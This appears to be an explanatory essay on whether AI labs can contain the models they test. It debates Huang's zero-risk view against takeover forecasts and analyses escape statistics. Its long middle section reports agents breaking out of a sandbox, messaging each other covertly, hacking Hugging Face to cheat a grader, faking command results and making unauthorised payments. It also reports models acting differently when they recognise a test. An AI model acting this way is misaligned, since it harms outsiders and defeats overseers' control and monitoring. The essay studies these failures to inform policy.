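Huang would probably reject the table's premise that a lab gains by continuing, because he thinks nobody forces a lab to launch. *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes his comparison to self-driving cars, in which a robotaxi's engineers have no idea how to handle some difficult condition. A rival may launch first, but it gains little commercial advantage if its taxi crashes.

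The labs' answer is that they race to develop models as well as to launch them. The employees asked for a way to pace automated AI development, which happens inside a company before customers see anything. Gao compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, in which AI's ability to create better AI passes a critical point. If he is right, a lab's best model is valuable primarily for AI research. A lab could cancel all its launches and still be racing, because it would be using its unreleased model to develop the next one. Robotaxis are different because a car being tested does not help design the next one.

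This is a good reply to "don't ship". It explains why pausing research would put a lab at a disadvantage, but it doesn't refute Huang's claim that nobody forces the labs to continue. A lab that runs a test it cannot contain because a competitor would otherwise overtake it has still made a choice, and the people whose computers its agents break into have no reason to accept competition as an excuse. The labs have a stronger argument when they say that one company's pause might achieve little. If the others carry on, the dangerous model will still arrive, perhaps a few months later and from a less careful lab.

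Amodei accepts more of Huang's principle than their argument suggests. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. On the last point, he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not make this conditional on what competitors do, so taken literally, it means Anthropic would stop even if nobody else did, which Gao says no one is willing to do.

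## The case that a halt is already warranted

Some researchers and campaigners already believe that nobody can build AI safely. Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it believed this. Others think the labs are close enough to losing control that they should stop while they can. They agree with Huang that a lab without control must stop, but disagree with him about whether the labs have it.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, gave the basic argument on a Future of Life Institute podcast: "we don't know what we're doing". She thinks developers are building a technology they can't control, and need time to learn how to control it and to know that each step is safe. She added that people may discover they can never know this in advance, and might then have to give up on superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at everything.

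Elmore would stop any lab that can't show it has control of its models, whereas Huang would close a lab that says containment is impossible. No leading lab has said that, so Huang's condition, as worded, is not met. But his comparison with self-driving cars supports Elmore's position, because he doesn't ask anyone to prove that a car maker could never meet the safety standards. If a lab's experiments can hurt outsiders, it is hard to see why it should get easier terms than a car maker.

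Elmore's rule also has a problem, because tests cover only the cases tested. If "know" means certainty, no lab could ever pass, and the pause would be permanent. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Hinton and many others signed in October 2025, set a standard that is at least possible to meet. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories did not say, however, who would judge whether a consensus exists.

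### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic on 8 September, had also worked at OpenAI. Sumsub's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safeguards After Researcher’s Warning* (2026) quotes him accusing the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), he also wrote that the industry understands the potential risks but is moving ahead anyway.

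Eight days later Hinton spoke at a private briefing for senators of both parties. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) reports that Hinton gave Congress "one year, perhaps" to legislate limits. He was worried about recursive self-improvement and supported a law requiring off switches in advanced models.

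That week Hinton also told CNN that a "kill switch" would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He can consistently want one anyway, since it would help for as long as people can use it. Huang singles him out as a prophet of doom, but a way to turn off advanced models is a modest request. Hinton also wants a ban on superintelligence, and neither measure requires today's labs to close.

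On 9 November, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he had spoken of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and later headed AI safety at a US government institute. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee.

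*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. Even if they didn't, he said, human self-determination would be over. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

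The subheading of Wells' article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is stronger than what Christiano said. He gave even odds only for development at full speed, and he did not say that most people would die in every takeover. He did tell the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most of them would die. That could be true even if the chance of dying that way were well under half, because AI would only have to be a more likely cause of death than any other single cause, such as cancer or heart disease.

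### What would have to stop

A halt could mean that a lab stops releasing models, stops training them or closes, and people who call for a halt do not all want the same kind. Huang's advice, "Don't ship", is the mildest, and a lab could follow it while the danger that Coxon and Christiano fear grew inside the company.

Stopping training would reach further, while still letting companies sell the models they have. In March 2023, an open letter asked all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The bill that Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, unveiled on the day of Huang's interview is more severe but applies to fewer systems. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Violators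 could face up to 20 years in prison, which *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it was "asking for too little to solve it". His TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, argued that the main issue is what happens once AI is smarter than humans. He wrote that developers could cross a critical threshold without noticing because the thresholds may not be obvious. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

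Even Yudkowsky's demand differs slightly from Huang's. Huang's would close a lab entirely, ending even the work that endangers nobody. Yudkowsky would let a company survive if it gave up large training runs, but he would make every other company and country give them up too. Closing a single lab would achieve little of what he wants, because competitors could hire its staff and buy its chips.

Christiano's demand is the narrowest of those that affect research. He wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take months at least, and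 possibly 6 to 12. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view.

The aim is to keep the ability to stop later. Suppose lab A finds a much better way to train models, and lab B steals it. If A then discovers that the resulting models are dangerous and wants to slow down, B has the same method and no reason to wait. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, also reads Christiano as arguing that theft makes it harder to stop even after people know that the systems are unacceptably dangerous.

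Huang tells companies to hold back when they have lost control, which assumes that holding back will still help by then. If Christiano is right, a lab has to be able to secure its discoveries before it makes any that it might regret.

One objection to a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic is that adversaries have their own researchers, who would keep making discoveries even with less to steal. The pause would then use up a lead that the two companies might need later, when slowing down matters more. Christiano answers that improvements to algorithms spread easily even without theft, so the lead they bring is smaller than it looks. Whether his pause makes sense therefore depends largely on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying the leaders, and he gave no figure for that.

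### Losing control before anyone can tell

Huang's rule relies on labs to notice that they lack control and to say so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, thinks they may not notice in time. He explained why to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, a week after Huang's interview.

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) states that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which are starting to train it to do the rest of the research. Kokotajlo guessed that they had about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. About a thousand agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and he expected automated research to use swarms hundreds of times larger. People, who now work like managers with AI employees, would become more like the board of an all-AI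 company and would rely on AI-written explanations to understand what was going on.

A board can oversee a company it doesn't run, but only if it has an independent way to check what the managers tell it. If AI does the research, writes the reports and runs the safety tests, a lab's statement that everything is under control is weak evidence, even if its executives believe it. Christiano expressed a similar worry in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

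Kokotajlo's argument supports stopping before the labs hand their research over to AI, which may be soon, rather than stopping what they are doing now. It depends on people no longer being able to check the research themselves, and until that point good test results are still some evidence that a lab has control. Without that condition, one could object that no lab could ever produce evidence in its favour, because the argument would treat misbehaviour as evidence of lost control and good behaviour as evidence only that the AI is hiding something.

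The same interview contains something close to the admission Huang's condition requires. By Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will work out a solution while rapidly improving itself. Christiano was talking about systems that don't exist yet, whereas Huang was imagining labs that say they cannot contain the models they are testing today. Someone could think a good sandbox will hold every current model and still want the labs to stop before building one it won't hold.

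### What the percentages mean

When Hinton says 10 per cent, he is reporting the strength of his belief after considering the arguments. An insurer can estimate a 1 per cent chance that a certain kind of house will burn down from records of thousands of such houses, but no comparable records exist for civilisations that built superintelligence. Huang is right that Hinton's figure does not come from an experiment, and Hinton, who has called such estimates a wild guess, would presumably agree.

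Such a number can still be useful. People who make many forecasts can check whether the events they call 10 per cent likely happen about a tenth of the time, and some forecasters consistently do well on this test. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in the same way, because there is only one case and no one would be left to check it if extinction happened, so the estimate is only as good as the reasons behind it.

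Taken literally, Huang's figure of zero means that no incident could ever change his mind. The usual rule for revising a probability is to multiply the odds by how much more likely the new evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9. If an incident is twice as likely in a world where the danger is real, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Someone who starts at zero stays there, because doubling zero gives zero.

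Huang could fairly object that people needn't assign a 10 per cent chance to every disaster somebody imagines, since a forecast that doesn't explain how the disaster would happen deserves a tiny probability. But Christiano and Kokotajlo do explain how it would happen. Huang's answer, that engineers can find faults and fix them, is a reason for a low probability. To justify zero, he would have to show that they will always do so in time. Even a low probability matters here, because a one in a thousand chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

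Much of the apparent conflict between the figures disappears once each has its event and its date attached:

| Who | Event | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, September 2026 | AI ends the world | 2030 | 0% |
| Huang, July 2026 | AI ends humanity | no date | "complete nonsense" |
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | within 1 year | nearer 10% than 1% |
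| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, at full speed | within 3 years | about 50% |

Hinton gave the 30-year figure to BBC radio. Other reports of his estimate give no date, and The News International describes it as the chance of AI "eventually" wiping out humanity. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35 per cent a year, or 1.4 per cent over four years. Many people would round that to zero in casual speech, so Huang's figure of zero by 2030 hardly contradicts Hinton's 10 per cent. Hinton's risk is probably not spread evenly, because in June he told Fortune (2026) that AI would match Einstein within 20 years, but perhaps not in the next few, which would put most of the danger after 2030.

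Christiano's figures contradict Huang's, because three years from November 2026 is still before 2030. They are also consistent with each other. He told Patel that the risk over the next year would be "significantly more" than 10 per cent if developers went ahead without precautions. A risk of 20 per cent a year, for instance, would compound to 49 per cent over three years. His 10 per cent figure is lower because it allows for the chance that developers slow down. Huang could in theory accept even odds of a takeover and still deny that the world would end, since humanity might survive under AI rule, but nothing he has said suggests that he would. His July remark to Axios gave no date, so it also contradicted Hinton's long-range forecast.

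### What surveys found

Hinton's figure was not unusual among AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

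The same survey also shows that these numbers are not very reliable. When the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10 per cent. It should not have been higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap suggests that many were reacting to the description more than estimating a probability.

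Forecasters have been less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. At the end, the median expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group changed the other's forecasts much. The superforecasters' estimate is the best support Huang could cite for a low risk, but it is still above zero.

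Their record on AI itself is weaker, however. In the same tournament they gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts were also too low, at 8.6 per cent. Underestimating how fast AI improves does not prove that someone has underestimated the danger, though faster progress leaves engineers less time to find faults. Both surveys were also finished before agents did much of the labs' own work, so they are poor evidence of what the respondents would say now.

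### Hinton and the radiologists

Huang's main evidence against Hinton is a forecast Hinton made in 2016. At a conference in Toronto, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then allowed that it might take ten. 董 reports that Huang told Klein he loves Hinton but hates his predictions, and said that AI had increased the demand for radiologists by helping them handle more cases and hospitals earn more.

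Hinton's advice was badly wrong as a forecast about jobs. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, found that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Radiologists earned 520,000 US dollars a year on average, about 48 per cent more than in 2015. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors. Hospitals also order more scans when scans become quicker to read. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient can increase its total use.

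Huang also has a point that false alarms can do harm. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that alarmism had scared people away from radiology, according to *From Jensen Huang*, a set of notes on the interview. Anyone who took Hinton's advice gave up a well-paid career, and patients have had to wait longer because fewer radiologists trained. A halt to AI research could also do harm by delaying medicines and other benefits, so the people calling for one need to weigh that harm.

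But Huang conceded in the same interview that the people who predicted AI would take over the studying of scans "were absolutely right" and that computer vision is now "completely superhuman". On his account, then, Hinton correctly predicted what AI would be able to do but misjudged how hospitals would use it. Fears of a takeover depend much more on predictions about what AI will be able to do. Radiologists kept their jobs because hospitals, patients and regulators still wanted them, whereas an AI that had escaped human control would not need anyone's permission to act.

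The miss is a reason to lower Hinton's estimate somewhat, because it suggests that he moves too quickly from what a machine can do to what will happen in the world. A takeover forecast involves several such moves, from a model having the wrong goals to its getting out of the lab and defeating every attempt to stop it. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. The miss has little bearing on Christiano's or Kokotajlo's estimates, which rest on their own knowledge of the labs.

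Hinton was also too certain in 2016. He called the outcome obvious and told people to act as if it had already happened. His 10 per cent forecast leaves a 90 per cent chance that what he warns of won't happen. *'Godfather of AI' says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026) reports that when he was asked in August about the world ten years from now, he said, "We have no idea what's going to happen". If his error about radiologists is a lesson in being too sure about AI, it applies more directly to a forecast of zero than to one of 10 per cent.

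## Can labs contain the models they test?

Huang would close the labs only if they had no way to contain their experiments. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is the best evidence on whether they can, because both companies published accounts of it and outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. Other incidents became public in the following months, but in several of them nobody had tried to cut the model off from the internet.

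### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company runs such tests before releasing a model to learn which safeguards it will need. To measure a model's full capability, the testers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. They also left out the detailed instructions to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions, both of which OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI already had monitors that read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on these tests.

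Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to Sol.

With so much switched off, OpenAI relied mainly on the sandbox to protect outsiders. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal service that had one. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and got online through it.

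OpenAI's agents had been trying to break out since the spring. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent worked on it for a long time, tried to break out and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the software service asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and answered them, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team saw both the messages and some of the forbidden internet use at about that time, but the people who led the response to the July incident did not understand what had been happening.

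The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI then found that agents had made themselves administrators of the service. It took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the route it knew about. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came up, agents were online again by another route.

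Agents stuck on their tasks inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions, so they attacked it to cheat. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed, and shared them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used logins like these, together with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers. They copied four private code repositories and collected keys to other parts of the company. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level control across several clusters.

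None of this raised their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer from a simpler cheat. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had found the answer, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, investigated the episode with METR, which evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the Senate a figure of about a thousand, which lies between the two. Some agents refused to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical". But Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

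The outside investigation covered the agents' behaviour in that one week. It did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were or how far the agents got, so the evidence on those points comes from the two companies.

### Discovery, harm and repairs

Hugging Face detected the intruder before OpenAI knew that anything had left its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous system of unknown origin. The company had used AI to help detect the attack, then tried to analyse it with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an open model on its own machines, which lends some support to Huang's view of open models.

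On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later a security alert at OpenAI led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that OpenAI's models were responsible. That was twelve days after the agents had got back online and a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. In the meantime, agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

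The known harm was small. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a similar one. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The agents also misused an account at another company and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service.

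But the damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for test answers. They held keys to Hugging Face's databases, internal messages and source code, and agents with a different goal could have used them to do far more damage.

OpenAI shut down the research model and blocked ExploitGym from running. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The longer-term repairs are of several kinds:

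- Risky tests now have to run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls.
- Monitors read the reasoning of every model at Sol's level or above whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation.
- If a severe alert goes off and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- New training rewards agents for reporting that a task is broken or stopping safely, instead of trying ever riskier methods.

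OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had tuned its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is more reliable for a repeat of the July incident than for a new kind. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) later reported gaps in OpenAI's July monitoring.

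OpenAI built a sandbox that it believed would keep the agents off the internet, but the sandbox failed to contain them in May and again in July.

### The other incidents of 2026

A week after disclosing its role, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI considered the intrusion isolated. About five weeks later, it no longer appeared isolated.

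In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had seen the episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. It grouped the episode with cases of agents "using the internet in unintended ways", which leaves open whether these agents had permission to be online.

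By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another, a model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

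Most of these incidents look like agents abusing access they already had rather than escaping. Forlini quotes OpenAI's decision to block models from the live internet during training and evaluation, a fix that would have been unnecessary if every test had already been offline. In such cases, the lab had deliberately left the model uncontained and was relying on it to behave, so its misbehavior was a failure of alignment.

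The same is probably true of the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model opened both public and non-public files there. The model got in on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the breach unacceptable, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that it may have affected three other government systems. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) drew on emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI.

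Anthropic's models have also escaped. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says that the two companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that left a way to get online, and on tasks so hard that the agents cheated. If a tester forgets to cut off the internet, containment fails without the model having to defeat anything difficult. Such a case is much better evidence about the lab's procedures than about how strong a sandbox needs to be.

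#### The British test

The clearest example of a test without containment was run by a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models. In July it asked agents to break into three simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI, the institute gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the filters against hacking. The instructions specified which networks the agents could attack, but agents went beyond those limits in 19 events (a different 19 from OpenAI's published cases). Two of the events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models.

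The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone is therefore not enough to establish whether they have become better behaved or only better at recognising a test.

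#### Models that nobody has released

The most worrying report, and the hardest to assess, is the 24 November Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that their company can release its strongest models safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

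The report does not establish that containment failed, since a model can be hard to contain without ever escaping. But it is evidence against Huang's assurance, six weeks earlier, that the technology was completely under control. The employees are better placed than he is to know how the newest models behave, though those who think the problem is fixable agree with him.

Any count of these incidents is a minimum. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that its list relies mostly on public reports, so companies may have failed to report or notice much more severe incidents. Unnoticed incidents are a serious possibility because OpenAI took months to find many of its own cases.

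### Faults to repair, or faults that grow with capability

Huang sees the Hugging Face intrusion as an engineering failure with a cause and a remedy. Several outside experts partly agree. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, as saying that the system appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, thought that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap the test by physically separating the computers from every outside network. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that the agent had cheated on a task someone had given it, and denied that it had run amok.

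The technical report contains a lot of evidence for this reading. Many separate workloads shared one login to the software service. The staff on call let a suspicious test continue. Nobody had connected these tests to existing monitors that could have caught the agents. OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Restoring every safeguard would spoil a test of what the model can do unrestrained, but a lab could presumably tell an agent firmly to leave other companies alone and still learn how good it is at hacking.

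Saxe also gave the argument for a more pessimistic reading. He said labs have run tests like these for years, but the models are now powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. On this view, the sandbox was no worse than earlier ones, but it could not contain more powerful models.

The events of the first week of July support him. OpenAI found a fault, traced its cause and repaired it, as Huang recommends, but the agents found another fault in the same service within two days. On 19 July, despite the repairs, agents running on yet another internal model found material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

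Training made matters worse in one run that helped to produce the research model. Agents looked for forbidden shortcuts increasingly often as the run went on. Some of these attempts had earned a reward, which made later agents more likely to repeat them. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by the blogger Zvi, describes another OpenAI model that persistently tried to get out of its sandboxes. It also cites British figures showing that Claude Mythos Preview tries to cheat on 7.8 per cent of tests and Sol on 12.6 per cent. Zvi argues that the labs must fix their training to stop this, and adds, "We do not know how to do that." One of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

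Pessimists can accept that engineers will repair every flaw they find and still expect escapes, because a more skilled model can find flaws that earlier models missed. Suppose a sandbox has a hundred unknown flaws. Today's model finds three and escapes, and the lab repairs them. The next model is more skilled, so it finds five more and also escapes, even though the earlier repairs worked.

Labs can use their own models to look for flaws in the sandbox first, which OpenAI has started to do. But the model that checks the sandbox is normally weaker than the one the lab will put in it, because if the stronger model were already safe to use for checking, the lab would have less need of the sandbox. A lab could instead start testing the new model under much stricter isolation and relax it in stages. That would take time, but it is ordinary engineering, and it would have suited a model that OpenAI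 had deliberately trained to be persistent.

If the faults were mostly due to carelessness, escapes should have become rare after OpenAI made its repairs in August, but if they grow with capability, escapes should return with each stronger model. The published cases so far favour the first explanation, since most of them date from before the repairs. The latest occurred on 6 October, when a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. OpenAI disclosed it within ten days rather than months. But a lab can take three months to notice an incident, so it is too early to conclude that escapes were rare in the autumn. The Axios report also suggests that the strongest models are causing problems again.

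### What "cannot be contained" would mean

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American something very close to what Huang later told Klein. "You're building the AI," he said. "You have to be able to contain it." Neither of them said how reliable the containment has to be.

Taken literally, Huang's condition applies to almost no model, because a lab can keep a model on a computer with no network connection in a locked room, or leave the computer switched off. But a model isolated this way is of little use for the work labs want agents to do, which includes installing software, running large experiments and helping to write the next model. Even the British institute, whose purpose is safety, gave its agents internet access because it wanted a realistic test. The practical question is how often containment fails while a model is doing useful work.

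If each run of an agent has the same small, independent chance p of an escape, the chance of no escape in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 100,000, a lab that makes 100,000 runs has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape. Labs work at this scale and beyond. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs from training and testing in its investigation.

| Chance of escape per run | At least one escape in 1,000 runs | In 100,000 runs | In 1 million runs |
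|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | nearly certain | nearly certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

A lab whose sandbox fails once in 100,000 runs contains its models 99.999 per cent of the time, but it should still expect about ten escapes in every million runs. Huang said in London that he would accept no incidents, which is a far stricter standard than being able to contain a model. To have a 99 per cent chance of a million runs without an incident, a lab would need to cut its failure rate to about 1 in 100 million runs.

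A lab would also have to know that it had contained its model, and testing alone can't establish that. If nothing escapes in 3,000 test runs, the lab can conclude only that the escape rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000, because at exactly that rate there would still be a 5 per cent chance of 3,000 clean runs. In general, if there are no escapes in n runs, the rate is probably below 3 divided by n. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, a lab would need 300 million clean runs. It would have to start again with each new model, because the old result would be weak evidence about a more capable one.

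#### Why the real figures could be better or worse

The calculation assumes that every run carries the same risk, but at OpenAI the risk varied widely. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Three thousand clean runs on short, solvable tasks would have given OpenAI almost no information about what a persistent agent does when it is stuck.

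The runs were not independent either. One agent found a way out and told the others, and hundreds used it. When agents can communicate, escapes come in clusters, so there may be fewer separate incidents than the table implies, but each is much worse. This is a good reason to treat any message between two isolated agents as a containment failure, even if nothing has reached the internet. OpenAI's staff saw such messages in May and did not treat them as one.

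Extra layers of protection can greatly reduce the risk of a harmful escape. If a sandbox fails once in 100,000 runs, and a monitor stops 99 out of every 100 escapes before they do harm, a harmful escape happens once in 10 million runs. Over a million runs, the monitor cuts the risk from near certainty to about 10 per cent. This doesn't require a perfect sandbox, and it is the best argument that Huang is right about engineering.

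The multiplication works only if an agent that defeats one layer still has to defeat the next. That was not true of OpenAI's software service, which agents used both to exchange messages and to get out. Monitors could have the same weakness. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts in the investigators' dataset contained command results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original record. A more capable model might fake results more convincingly or manage to alter the record, and the monitor would then be most likely to fail on the runs in which the sandbox had already failed.

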